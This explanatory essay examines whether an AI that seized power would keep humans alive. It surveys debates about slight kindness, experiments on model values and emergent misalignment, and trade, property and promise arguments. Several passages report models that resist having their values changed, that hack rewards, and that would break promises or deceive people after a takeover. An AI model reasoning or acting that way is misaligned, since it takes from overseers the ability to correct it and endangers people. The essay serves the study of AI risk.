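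An AI might start out kind but abandon that kindness as it makes its aims more consistent. One of Christiano's critics compared this with people who once cared about the gods that made their crops grow. Their descendants stopped caring because they no longer believed that "god" described anything real, not because they decided to be cruel. A superintelligence might come to see "the preferences of existing weak agents" as a similarly confused idea.

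Soares gives the example of an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. Once the AI noticed the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to distant people or drop it altogether. But another of his examples suggests that reflection can also strengthen a weak motive. He describes a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a faint doubt about it, which eventually leads them to reform. A small amount of kindness could grow in the same way.

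Christiano doubted that long reflection would make humans lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness at all would guide its own development towards something recognisably kind. The critic replied that the AI would approve of the result, but people might be horrified by it. None of them had evidence about how a superintelligence would revise its aims, so reflection is a better reason for wide uncertainty than for confidence on either side.

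### What an AI might learn from human text

Much of the 2023 debate concerned minds in general. One later commenter thought it should have focused on the AIs that people are likely to build first, which will probably learn a great deal from human writing and then be trained further to be helpful. Human writing often expresses concern for others. The commenter didn't expect this training to solve alignment, but thought it substantially raised the odds of an AI that was slightly nice.

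Yudkowsky sees only a "distant glimmer of hope" in this. In the *Transcript* he accepts that an AI trained on human data probably understands some things about human values, since it has to predict what people will decide. But an AI could understand those values without caring about people, just as a skilled torturer understands pain. Developers would need to find human values within the AI's knowledge and make the AI act on them, which he says they have no obvious way to do.

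Human writing also describes many kinds of people. Another commenter argued that a model able to imitate anyone from the Buddha to Stalin might behave like either under the right conditions. On this view, even if an AI inherits a little kindness from human writing, we can infer very little from that about how it would treat people once it had power.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a more generous version of the argument, in which an AI acquires a faint preference for nearly every idea in its training data. They think humans do something like this, and predict that at least one reader of their book will bring 41 stones into the house to prove a point, because a parable in the book concerns aliens who care about the number of stones in a nest. They suspect the habit is peculiar to humans, perhaps because of peer pressure. They add that an AI with this habit would care about Hell roughly as much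 as Heaven unless something biased it towards ideas that people speak well of. Training an AI to be helpful might supply such a bias, but nobody knows whether the bias would remain after a takeover.

### Experiments on the values of current models

Researchers can test whether language models have consistent preferences at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one. They represented the value of each outcome to a model as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

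P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a loop, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models also had more similar values to each other, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training data overlaps.

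Some of those values were strange. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, but they were also less willing to have their values changed.

This evidence gives both sides some support. The models valued human lives, which is closer to Christiano's messy preferences than to complete indifference. But nobody intended the exchange rates, and a very powerful AI that acted on them might treat people in ways they would hate.

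The rates also vary with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models with 50 outcomes. The questions were asked either with no setting or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The sum of money a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89.

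A factor of two or three hardly matters to an argument about millionths and trillionths, as long as some concern for people is always present. But some changes mattered more. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three settings. An estimate of how much a model values human life therefore describes the model in a particular role.

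Other experiments show that a small amount of further training can make a model's behaviour much worse. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar effects from realistic reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by cheating.

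Soligo and colleagues traced the effect in one model to a single direction in its internal activity. When they added that direction to a normal version of the model, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned. Removing it from the misaligned version stopped the bad behaviour. This suggests that a fairly simple internal change can affect behaviour across many subjects. That makes good behaviour look fragile, but it also gives developers something to monitor.

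Kinder training text may not prevent such changes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different initial training and found that this training affected how they normally behaved. But all four became misaligned after further training on any of three narrow datasets known to cause emergent misalignment.

### Why the experiments can't settle the question

These experiments mostly record what models write when someone asks them a question. The utility scores come from choices between descriptions, so they don't measure what share of its own resources a model would spend on people. The models also had no chance to rebuild themselves or to think for years about their aims, and Soares expects any kindness to disappear during that process.

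Some AIs would also be more likely to take over than others. Suppose 90% of powerful AIs cared slightly about people, and that those AIs had a 10% chance of taking over while the others had a 60% chance. Only 60% of the AIs that took over would then care slightly about people. Researchers who measured the values of ordinary models would overestimate how likely the AI in charge was to care.

One reader of the Redwood Research notes took this reasoning much further, imagining an AI that assigns −1 to killing a person, +10 to letting people use a star, and +1,000 to keeping the star for its own use. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to spare them, but it would never give them a star. The reader thought training had only about a 1% chance of producing a preference like this in an AI that took over, because developers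 good enough to instil it would probably have prevented the takeover.

Greenblatt, by contrast, thought there was perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 30% chance that it would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to this. His figures include motives that come from trade with other beings, so they aren't estimates of kindness alone. The reader who estimated 1% also treats kindness mainly as something developers achieve, whereas Christiano expected it to arise by accident. An AI could escape its developers' control because of one serious flaw and still have picked up some concern for people elsewhere in training.

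### An AI that wants to harm or change people

If training can leave an AI with a faint wish for people to live, it could also make the AI want them to suffer. A commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a tiny amount of kindness, one part in a trillion, wouldn't also take a tiny amount of pleasure in its enemies' suffering or in exercising arbitrary power. The commenter thought dying might be better than whatever that mixture of motives led to.

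Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflicted with their survival. It might dislike humans, or specifically want to turn Earth into a giant data centre. He thought such preferences were more likely to cause human extinction than complete indifference was. But he thought training was much less likely than evolution to produce spite, because spite would rarely benefit an AI. An AI that learned to make threats would probably use them as a means to some other end.

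The commenter suggested two ways spite could arise anyway. Developers might train AIs to compete against each other, which could reward vindictiveness, or they might try to teach an AI justice and give it a desire to punish. Emergent misalignment is a third possibility. In *Alignment Pretraining*, one misaligned model recommended "absolute censorship" to limit cultural and political diversity, and another answered that men should hold most decision-making power. These answers resemble the views of human tyrants more than the indifference of an AI that pursues only energy. Learning from human text may make an AI less likely to be indifferent and more likely to be kind or cruel.

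Greenblatt estimates about an 8% chance that active motives to kill or alter people would cause many deaths, and a 4% chance that they would cause extinction. These figures are low partly because he thinks an AI that reflected on a hostile preference would probably replace it with one less specific to the people now alive. The same reasoning would apply to a preference for treating those people kindly. If reflection removes most specific preferences about living humans, it makes both cruelty and kindness less likely, and more of Greenblatt's 85% would have to come from trade.

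## Whether caring slightly is enough to keep people alive

An AI that cares slightly about people could still let them die. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that a small motive to keep people alive would fail about 20% of the time. One of his readers took the opposite view, that small motives normally make no difference and an AI would need some extra feature before it acted on them.

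The disagreement is about deaths from industrial expansion. Greenblatt doesn't expect a slight preference for keeping people alive to prevent much killing during the takeover itself, and simple arithmetic supports him. If killing people raised an AI's chance of winning by one in a million, sparing them would mean giving up a millionth of everything it hoped to gain, which is a thousand times more than an AI willing to give up a billionth would accept.

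### A fixed share or the best use

An AI might care about people by setting aside a fixed share of its resources for them, which is how Christiano measured kindness. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so an AI that set aside a billionth of them would give up 20 galaxies to spare people.

Alternatively, an AI might compare each use of its resources with the best alternative. Suppose it has linear returns, so that every galaxy is worth one unit to it however many it already has. It can reach N galaxies, it values Earth's survival at v units, and sparing Earth would lose it g galaxies. It ends up with v + N − g if it spares Earth and N if it doesn't, so it spares Earth only if

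v > g

The AI's total wealth, N, does not affect the decision. If the AI values Earth's survival at half a galaxy, it will not give up one galaxy to save Earth, whether it owns ten galaxies or 20 billion.

Such an AI could care a great deal about people by ordinary standards and still not care enough to keep them alive. A month's delay loses about 0.3 galaxies on average. An AI that valued Earth's survival at a tenth of a galaxy, or roughly ten billion stars, would wait ten days for people to reach safety but not a month.

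Greenblatt's critic compared this AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. She buys only peaches, rather than one apple for every hundred peaches, and with a bigger grocery budget she just buys more peaches. Even if she liked some variety, her five favourite fruits might be enough for her, and she would never buy an apple if it ranked tenth.

The analogy assumes that the two fruits have similar prices. If apples cost a thousandth as much as peaches, the buyer would get more for her money by buying apples. Even an AI of this kind is therefore more likely to keep people alive if doing so uses few resources, but what counts as few depends on the number of galaxies it would lose, not the share.

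Diminishing returns would change the result. Suppose the AI's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the number of galaxies it has. Losing g galaxies out of N then costs it

ln N − ln(N − g) ≈ g / N

If this AI gives up one galaxy out of 20 billion, it loses 0.05 billionths of a unit, where a unit is what it gains by multiplying its number of galaxies by about 2.7. A preference for Earth worth 0.1 billionths of a unit would outweigh that loss. The critic accused Greenblatt of assuming something like this without saying so.

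### Do people count their galaxies first?

Greenblatt denied assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He defined caring slightly as being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He distinguished this from the shopper's attitude to apples, which he called a slight preference.

He cited human behaviour as evidence. Even fairly utilitarian people, he argued, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when sparing them meant giving up so little. They respect the inhabitants' small claim without first working out how much they themselves own. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not respect such claims, since it would see no reason to favour the creatures already using the matter.

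A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* described a similar motive as respect for boundaries. An AI with this motive wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would avoid trampling on any that already existed. The motive works more like a rule than a budget, much as a person who won't steal doesn't weigh the value of each wallet against her honesty.

Another reader doubted that people respect others' preferences as much as Greenblatt thinks. The reader imagined a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality tells them to build a machine that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children. Many humans would want to stop them by force. The example shows that human respect for others' preferences has limits, but the humans would be intervening to keep the children alive. It is therefore better evidence that a caring AI would interfere with people than that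 it would kill them for their atoms.

The critic mainly answered that Greenblatt's kind of caring suits humans but is a poor fit for AIs shaped by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. Another commenter thought that ignoring absolute quantities would badly damage a superintelligence's other abilities. That seems too strong, because an AI could reason accurately about absolute quantities, such as the number of galaxies, and still follow a rule against killing people.

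Another reader calculated how much computation a comfortable human life would displace. If each person needed 8,000 kilograms of matter, and the best possible computer did 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram, each second of one person's life would displace about 10³⁹ operations. The reader estimated that all of today's computers would need three billion years to do that many. Yet 8,000 kilograms each for eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. Whether the sacrifice seems enormous or negligible to the AI therefore depends on which kind of caring it has.

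The AIs that take over may also be more likely to have linear returns, because people could more easily persuade AIs with diminishing returns not to rebel. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI with linear returns that wants paperclips and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. If its satisfaction rose only with the square root of its resources, a guaranteed quarter would be as good as the gamble, and with more steeply diminishing returns it would settle for less. An AI that takes over might still follow a rule against killing, but diminishing returns are a less promising reason to expect people to survive.

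None of this gives a probability for either kind of caring. One of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that his argument that sparing people would take few resources can't give one either. Needing few resources makes an AI likely to spare people if it sets aside shares of its resources for what it cares about, but doesn't make it more likely to set aside those shares.

Asking current models what they prefer won't settle the matter either. The critic described a model that chooses somewhat at random, picking better options more often. Suppose it picks "a preserved Earth" 1% of the time when asked for a quick choice. If preserving Earth takes five steps, and the model chooses afresh at each step with the same odds, it will finish only once in ten billion attempts. An AI that stuck to its plans would succeed much more often, but the example shows how a weak preference in a questionnaire can have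 almost no effect on what a system does.

### Caring slightly about a great many things

An AI might set aside a share of its resources for everything it cares about and still leave too little to keep people alive. If it had a billion equally strong preferences, each could get at most a billionth of its resources. With a trillion, each could get at most a trillionth, and the AI would wait about two days for people's sake.

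Yudkowsky makes a similar point with his example of Bernard Arnault. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, his $170 billion would run out before he had paid for three billion of them. There are far more than three billion things he could spend it on, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

But an AI is more likely to care about people's survival than about a random item on the list, because AIs learn from text that people wrote, mostly about people, and an AI that has just taken over the world will have dealt with them constantly. Some preferences can also be satisfied together. If an AI cared slightly about humans, whales, forests and old cathedrals, one delay could protect them all, and the AI could give up as much for that delay as it would for all of them separately. The preferences that compete with human survival are those that require the AI to expand quickly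 or use Earth for something else.

Caring about other animals could still make people harder to save. One reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that values humans no more than whales or chimpanzees. It couldn't just put people in shelters, because it would also want to save animals that depend on whole ecosystems. Greenblatt thought an AI would more naturally give extra weight to human preferences. The reader answered that saving the animals would take a lot more resources unless the AI cared about them far less than about people.

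### Impatience

Almost all estimates of how much an AI would lose by sparing people assume that it is patient, meaning that it values having a galaxy in a billion years as much as having one today. Christiano listed high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people, and Greenblatt thinks caring slightly might not be enough to keep people alive if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it values.

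Even slight impatience would make a delay matter much more to an AI. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about one part in 1,200 of that value from a month's delay. That is around 55 million times the share of galaxies it would lose. For the loss from a month's delay to be less than a billionth, the AI would have to discount the future by less than about one part in 80 million per year, and few people are anywhere near that patient.

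Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a long campaign and more reason to accept a deal. This offers real protection from extremely impatient AIs. If an AI's rewards lost half their value every month, a takeover that lasted a year would leave it with less than a thousandth of the original value. But if they lost 1% a year, the same takeover would lose it only 1%. An AI could easily be patient enough to take over the world but still unwilling to wait a month to spare people.

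### Neglect and mistakes

An AI might also care enough about keeping people alive but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. For example, everyone at a construction firm might agree that saving a rare beetle is worth a dollar, but if nobody has the task of looking for beetles, the firm may destroy them anyway.

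He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion would probably handle small priorities better than a construction firm does, and he considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely. People are also much harder to overlook than beetles, particularly for an AI that has just taken power from them. Delay may be the greater danger, because fast-growing industry could make Earth unlivable in about a year. An AI that waited that long to decide whether to keep people alive might be too late to save them.

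One forum commenter argued that even thinking about people would burden an AI more than giving up Earth's sunlight, because allowing for them would complicate its plans and models for everything else. This burden would be heaviest at the start, when the AI had the least computing power, and would later become trivial, as would the burden of policing people.

### Caring about an altered humanity

An AI might keep only an "optimized" imitation of humanity, which Soares doesn't count as survival. He compared people to horses, many of which lost their role when cars arrived. Those that remain are alive largely because some people enjoy having them around. For people to survive in the same way, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than having any puppets it could make from the same material.

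An AI that cares slightly about people might accept substitutes that take fewer resources. One of Greenblatt's readers suggested that a preference for living humans could resemble a child's wish for a pet, which a plush toy sometimes satisfies. Greenblatt's critic added that an AI acting on faint motives might have many other faint motives concerning Earth, such as making it beautiful, growing its economy or filling it with intelligent life. Some of these would kill everyone if the AI pursued them far enough. Greenblatt replied that an AI could use Earth for something else and still keep people alive elsewhere with few resources.

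A fixed budget doesn't solve this problem, because the rest of the AI's values still influence what it uses the budget for. The cases in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* illustrate this.

People don't always want to improve what they love. Another forum commenter observed that someone who loves her country's culture might rewrite most of it if she could, whereas most people wouldn't take their friends apart and reassemble them more attractively. The commenter attributed this to people having objected to clumsy or domineering care for thousands of years, often with the power to make others listen. After a takeover, people could still object, but the AI would not have to listen, so whether it left them as they are would depend on how much it had already come to respect their wishes.

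### Survival that some people would call death

Greenblatt counts forced uploading as death only for people who would still object on reflection. One reader thought many people would come to accept it, but that most, given their current beliefs, would consider it closer to death than to life. Another suspected that many religious people would prefer an ordinary death to life as an upload in an alien zoo.

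Consent doesn't always make the case clearer. An AI might destroy the environment and then offer people a choice between a cramped shelter and a digital life a thousand times richer. Most people would probably choose the digital life, but the AI would have set the options. It might also decide not to ask, believing it already knows what people would want after a month's thought.

How often this happens depends on what an AI gains by uploading people instead of sheltering them. Greenblatt thought uploads might take far fewer resources than preserving Earth. In later comments, he argued that they save much less compared with shelters, because the main drawback of both is the delay while the AI rounds people up. If so, an AI that respected people's wishes even slightly would favour shelters. His reader thought that keeping "parochial humans exactly as is" was too specific an aim for a slightly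 nice AI.

Greenblatt agrees that people are dead if an AI records everyone's brain and never runs the recordings. He expects an AI that made copies to run some of them if it had any reason to, since this would take few resources. But an AI might keep the recordings only to trade them. Soares asked how to describe what happened to someone whose copy first wakes up in an alien zoo billions of years later, or whose mind the aliens distort before restoring her.

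An AI could also keep people alive the way a zoo keeps animals, with food and safety but no say in anything. Under Greenblatt's definition, these people have survived, although Levin put a tiny remnant living in such conditions in the same category as extinction.

Humanity could go extinct without being killed. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* didn't count it as killing if an AI let everyone live a normal lifespan but didn't let human civilisation continue afterwards. If the AI prevented births, the last person would die of old age in little over a century. Greenblatt's definition would count this as extinction, because the takeover would have caused it within 300 years. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* expects a similar outcome even if superintelligence is somewhat nice, with most biological humans having died, died out or become uploads with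 doubtful consent within 10 to 80 years. By contrast, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even slight concern for human welfare would probably keep people alive, with few resources but no limit on how well they could live with them.

### How the answers change the estimate

If AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive in 85% of takeovers, as Greenblatt estimates, and that motive is enough in 80% of those cases, people survive industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of takeovers, which he rounds to 70%. His final figure is slightly higher because some AIs would have much stronger motives and others might not want to expand quickly.

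The critic's argument could cut the 68% to 34%. This would happen if half of the AIs with a small motive to keep people alive compared each use of resources with the best alternative, and valued people less than the galaxies the AIs would lose by sparing them.

The definition of death can matter just as much. The next table starts from Greenblatt's rounded 70% and uses a range of invented values for the share of surviving worlds that contain only forced uploads, stored copies or altered people.

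| Share of surviving worlds that someone counts as death | Survival | Death or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% |
| One in ten | 63% | 37% |
| Half | 35% | 65% |
| Nine in ten | 7% | 93% |

Greenblatt said that counting all uploading of people without their informed consent as death would barely change his numbers, which puts him near the top of the table. Soares is near the bottom because he expects most of the ways an AI might preserve people to involve a step most people would call death.

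Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, from about 25% to 35%. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%, compared with 15% for extinction from industrial expansion in the notes. He said uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of this change.

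Greenblatt also gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping them alive. By Ord's figures, a ten-billionth would cover a delay of about six and a half months. The reader who had questioned whether AIs would set aside shares called the 35% estimate high, but "not crazy". That reader had earlier said the chance of people surviving through AI niceness was at most about 25%, and personally favoured a much lower number.

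## Practical reasons for an AI to keep people alive

An AI that does not care about people might still keep them alive because they are useful. They could work for it, help it win power or teach it things. It may also have made them promises it has some reason to keep. Most of these reasons weaken as the AI becomes more capable, and several would protect only a small part of humanity.

### Workers and allies

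People are hardest to replace at the start, when killing the workers who supply an AI's chips and electricity could shut it down too. People lose this protection when robots can do all of this work, including mining the materials for more robots and repairing broken ones.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why AIs could take longer than many people expect to surpass humans at every job. Human brains evolved to handle messy physical objects such as laundry, and training data for some kinds of work may be hard to get. AIs could be superhuman at most tasks and still be less efficient than people at a seemingly random set of jobs. But Salib and Goldstein don't expect people to keep their general lead in physical work for long.

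An AI's need for human labour could prevent extinction for a time without preventing mass death. If the AI needed only one person in a thousand, it would have a reason to keep alive eight million workers and whoever fed and looked after them, but not the other billions.

An AI might also need people to help it take power, perhaps by lending it computers or defending it in public. Conquerors have often treated such helpers well. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, a writer, points out that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico because this made the country easier to run. The city of Tlaxcala, which had fought on Spain's side, kept some of its lands. Assadi also says that the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

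These conquerors were few and needed local people to govern for them, but an AI could run every office with copies of itself. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also note that many people in history betrayed their backers as soon as they had power. Human allies would be safe for as long as the AI risked losing power without them, which might be only until it controlled its own factories and weapons.

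### People as a source of knowledge

Early on, an AI could learn a lot from people. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that Soares had left out people's value to science. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi notes that the most important data for advanced models comes from internet users and specialist data firms. He adds that an AI shut in a room could discover new facts about chess but not about geography. Once an AI had its own cameras, laboratories and robots, it would no longer need people to tell it about the world.

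An AI that had taken over might keep people alive to study them. Humans are the only species known to have built AI, and an AI might want to understand where it came from. But it could record most of what people know, and it could study human behaviour without keeping all eight billion people alive. Curiosity would give it a reason to keep perhaps a few thousand people, or recordings of them, for as long as it could learn from them. Keeping a few thousand people alive could prevent extinction for a long time, even if nearly everyone else died.

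### Comparative advantage

Some people expect trade to protect humanity even after AIs are better at everything. They rely on the law of comparative advantage, an economic rule which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is more productive in every industry. Yudkowsky, who thinks the rule won't save people, explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

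| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To end up with 30 of each by trading | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so Sylvania should specialise in hot dogs.

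Suppose Sylvania swaps 15 hot dogs for 30 buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in nine, which takes 25 hours in total. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and no buns. Each country ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade has saved Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

Now suppose that Freedonia could save three hours by seizing Sylvania's farmland. Both countries would still gain from trade, but Freedonia would gain more from conquest. The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and it assumes that the Sylvanians will go on living either way. An AI that cared nothing about people would have a third option, which is to take the land and energy that keep them alive. If killing people were easy, it would gain from keeping a person alive only if

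value of the person's work > value of what the AI could do with the resources that keep the person alive

When cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, so in principle their owners could still get something for their work. But if a horse did $8 worth of work a day and ate $10 worth of hay, its owner lost money by keeping it. The horse population fell dramatically. Yudkowsky makes the same point about European colonists in America, who could have traded peacefully with Native Americans but did not necessarily value their labour more than their land.

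A rough calculation suggests that an AI could get more work out of sunlight by powering chips than by feeding people. If crops turn 1% of sunlight into food, feeding one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20% would turn the same light into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run about two advanced AI chips day and night. If two chips could run an AI that worked as fast and as well as a person, it would do about four times as much work as someone with a 40-hour week, who works less than a quarter of the time. This ignores the resources needed to make the chips and panels, which would matter a great deal while chips were scarce.

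Restrepo (2025) finds a similar limit on wages in a model economy where computers can do all valuable work. Wages in the model approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. That value could be high or low, but a worker paid that much might not be able to buy enough food. Barnett (2025) explores this possibility in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*.

To survive by trading with an AI, people would also need to be its cheapest source of what they sell. Yudkowsky compares buying sunlight from an AI to selling Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault wanted the cookie that much, he could buy one for less elsewhere. Soares thinks an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that didn't ask for payment. In his view, cows have partly escaped this because people don't yet know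 how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful.

### Could trade with people last?

Salib and Goldstein make the best case that an AI could have practical reasons to keep people alive. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at every task. If it is short of chips, using some to steer maintenance robots around its data centre leaves fewer for finding primes. It would do better to hire people for the maintenance, since they don't need chips to live, and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas. The better it became at finding primes, the more it would lose by doing the maintenance itself, so people could stay useful however intelligent it became.

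The argument depends on which resource the AI lacks. If it were short of energy, people would be competing with it for what it needed most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then seize the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a powerful AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the bottleneck again.

However, an AI short of chips would build more chip factories until something else ran short, such as energy, raw materials or the planet's capacity to shed waste heat. People need all of these to some degree, so a chip shortage seems more likely to protect them for a while than indefinitely.

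Practical difficulties could end trade between people and an AI sooner. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined server racks so delicate that an AI would find it easier to sweep the floor around them than to explain to a person which broom to use. Salib agreed that such difficulties can prevent trade, and that if far more people wanted work than the AI needed, wages could fall almost to zero and everyone would die.

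### Legal rights and the value of peace

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They illustrate the benefits with a game in which an AI and humanity each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

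Enforceable contracts also let the two sides trade. Each trade gives each side only three points, but they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has just over 5,000 points, more than it could have got by attacking.

This works only if both sides expect trade to continue indefinitely, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose that after each trade there is a 0.1% chance that the AI no longer needs people and kills them. On average, people would earn 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 points before that happened, so they would do better to attack first and get 5,000. An AI that expected this might attack even earlier. Trade would be worth more than 5,000 points to people only if the chance of its ending were below 0.06% each time. The points are invented, but the example shows that a small risk of the AI no longer needing people can undermine peace long before that happens.

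Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people at almost no risk and had no use for their work. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They aim their proposal at AIs of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but would still lose a lot in a war.

The argument from trade is therefore mainly about the probability of takeover. An AI that grows rich by honouring contracts has not taken over, and human courts could no longer enforce those contracts if it did. Trade would reduce the probability of death given takeover only if the AI still gained from it after taking over.

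### Owning property without working

People might be able to live on what they already own instead of working. In *Life after work*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence, but still expect most people to be much better off, partly because people also earn income from investments. Living on that income would require AIs to respect the property of people who produce nothing.

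Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, thinks AIs would respect people's property if the law also protected property owned by AIs. He asks why the other 49 US states don't seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for each American outside the state. They could change the law and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then worry about being next and stop investing. In the AXRP interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories.

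AIs would have a similar reason to leave people's property alone. Filan objected that AIs could agree to take property only from those who do nothing useful, which would leave every working AI safe. Assadi replied that each AI could expect newer models to make it obsolete one day, so it would not want a rule that allowed others to kill the useless and take their savings. Filan thought AIs might avoid obsolescence because they would be easier to upgrade than people. Assadi questioned whether they would be easier to upgrade, since people might be upgraded too, particularly if they became uploads.

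This argument could give AIs a reason to keep people alive long after human labour had lost its value, but only in a society of AIs that fear one another. Assadi says it fails if one AI quickly overtakes everyone else. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at only 5–10%, although slower progress could also leave a single AI in charge.

Whether breaking a promise hurts the stronger side depends partly on how many other parties it must deal with. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the treaties that Europeans broke with Native Americans as evidence that promises often fail when one side is much stronger. Assadi argues that the United States hurt itself by breaking its agreements with the Cherokees, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars that followed were more costly. Both can be right, because the United States still had other tribes to deal with, whereas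 an AI with no rivals and no further use for people would lose nothing by breaking its promises to them.

### Would an AI keep its promises?

While people could still shut an AI down, they might agree to let it become a superintelligence in return for a promise to keep them alive and give them part of the universe. Salib and Goldstein think no contract could enforce such a promise, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to hear the case.

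Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the AI would keep its word voluntarily. They explain human honour much as they explain human kindness, as an instinct that evolution could produce more easily than a careful calculation about reputation. An AI could make the calculation instead, and once it was superintelligent, people could not punish it for dishonesty or reward it for honesty.

A deal could fail even if both sides wanted it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory that knows a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the laboratory's own AI. The laboratory and its AI would both benefit from a deal to stop the competitor. But people could not tell whether the AI's promise would last or was a lie or an honest mistake, and they could not trust any tools the AI gave them to check.

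They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. If the dealer knows that the buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one, he can sell a broken one just as easily.

Superintelligences might be able to solve this problem among themselves. In research published in 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different. Each can inspect the other's code, but people can't inspect an AI's mind that well.

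This is a strong argument against giving an AI power in exchange for a promise, but weaker evidence that an AI would break every promise after a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares think that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals. They expect this to fail as the AIs become superintelligent, and compare it to how most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

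If a faint preference for keeping promises did survive, it might be enough to save people, because sparing them would take so few resources. Slight concern for people might be enough for the same reason.

### Postponing death and preventing it

Most practical reasons to keep people alive would only delay their deaths. Workers, allies and informants are useful until the AI can replace them, and an AI that cared nothing about them would then have no reason to let them live. People could survive beyond that point if AIs continued to fear losing their own property, or if the AI had made a promise that it valued for its own sake. Trade could also protect people, but only if their work somehow stayed more valuable than the resources that kept them alive.

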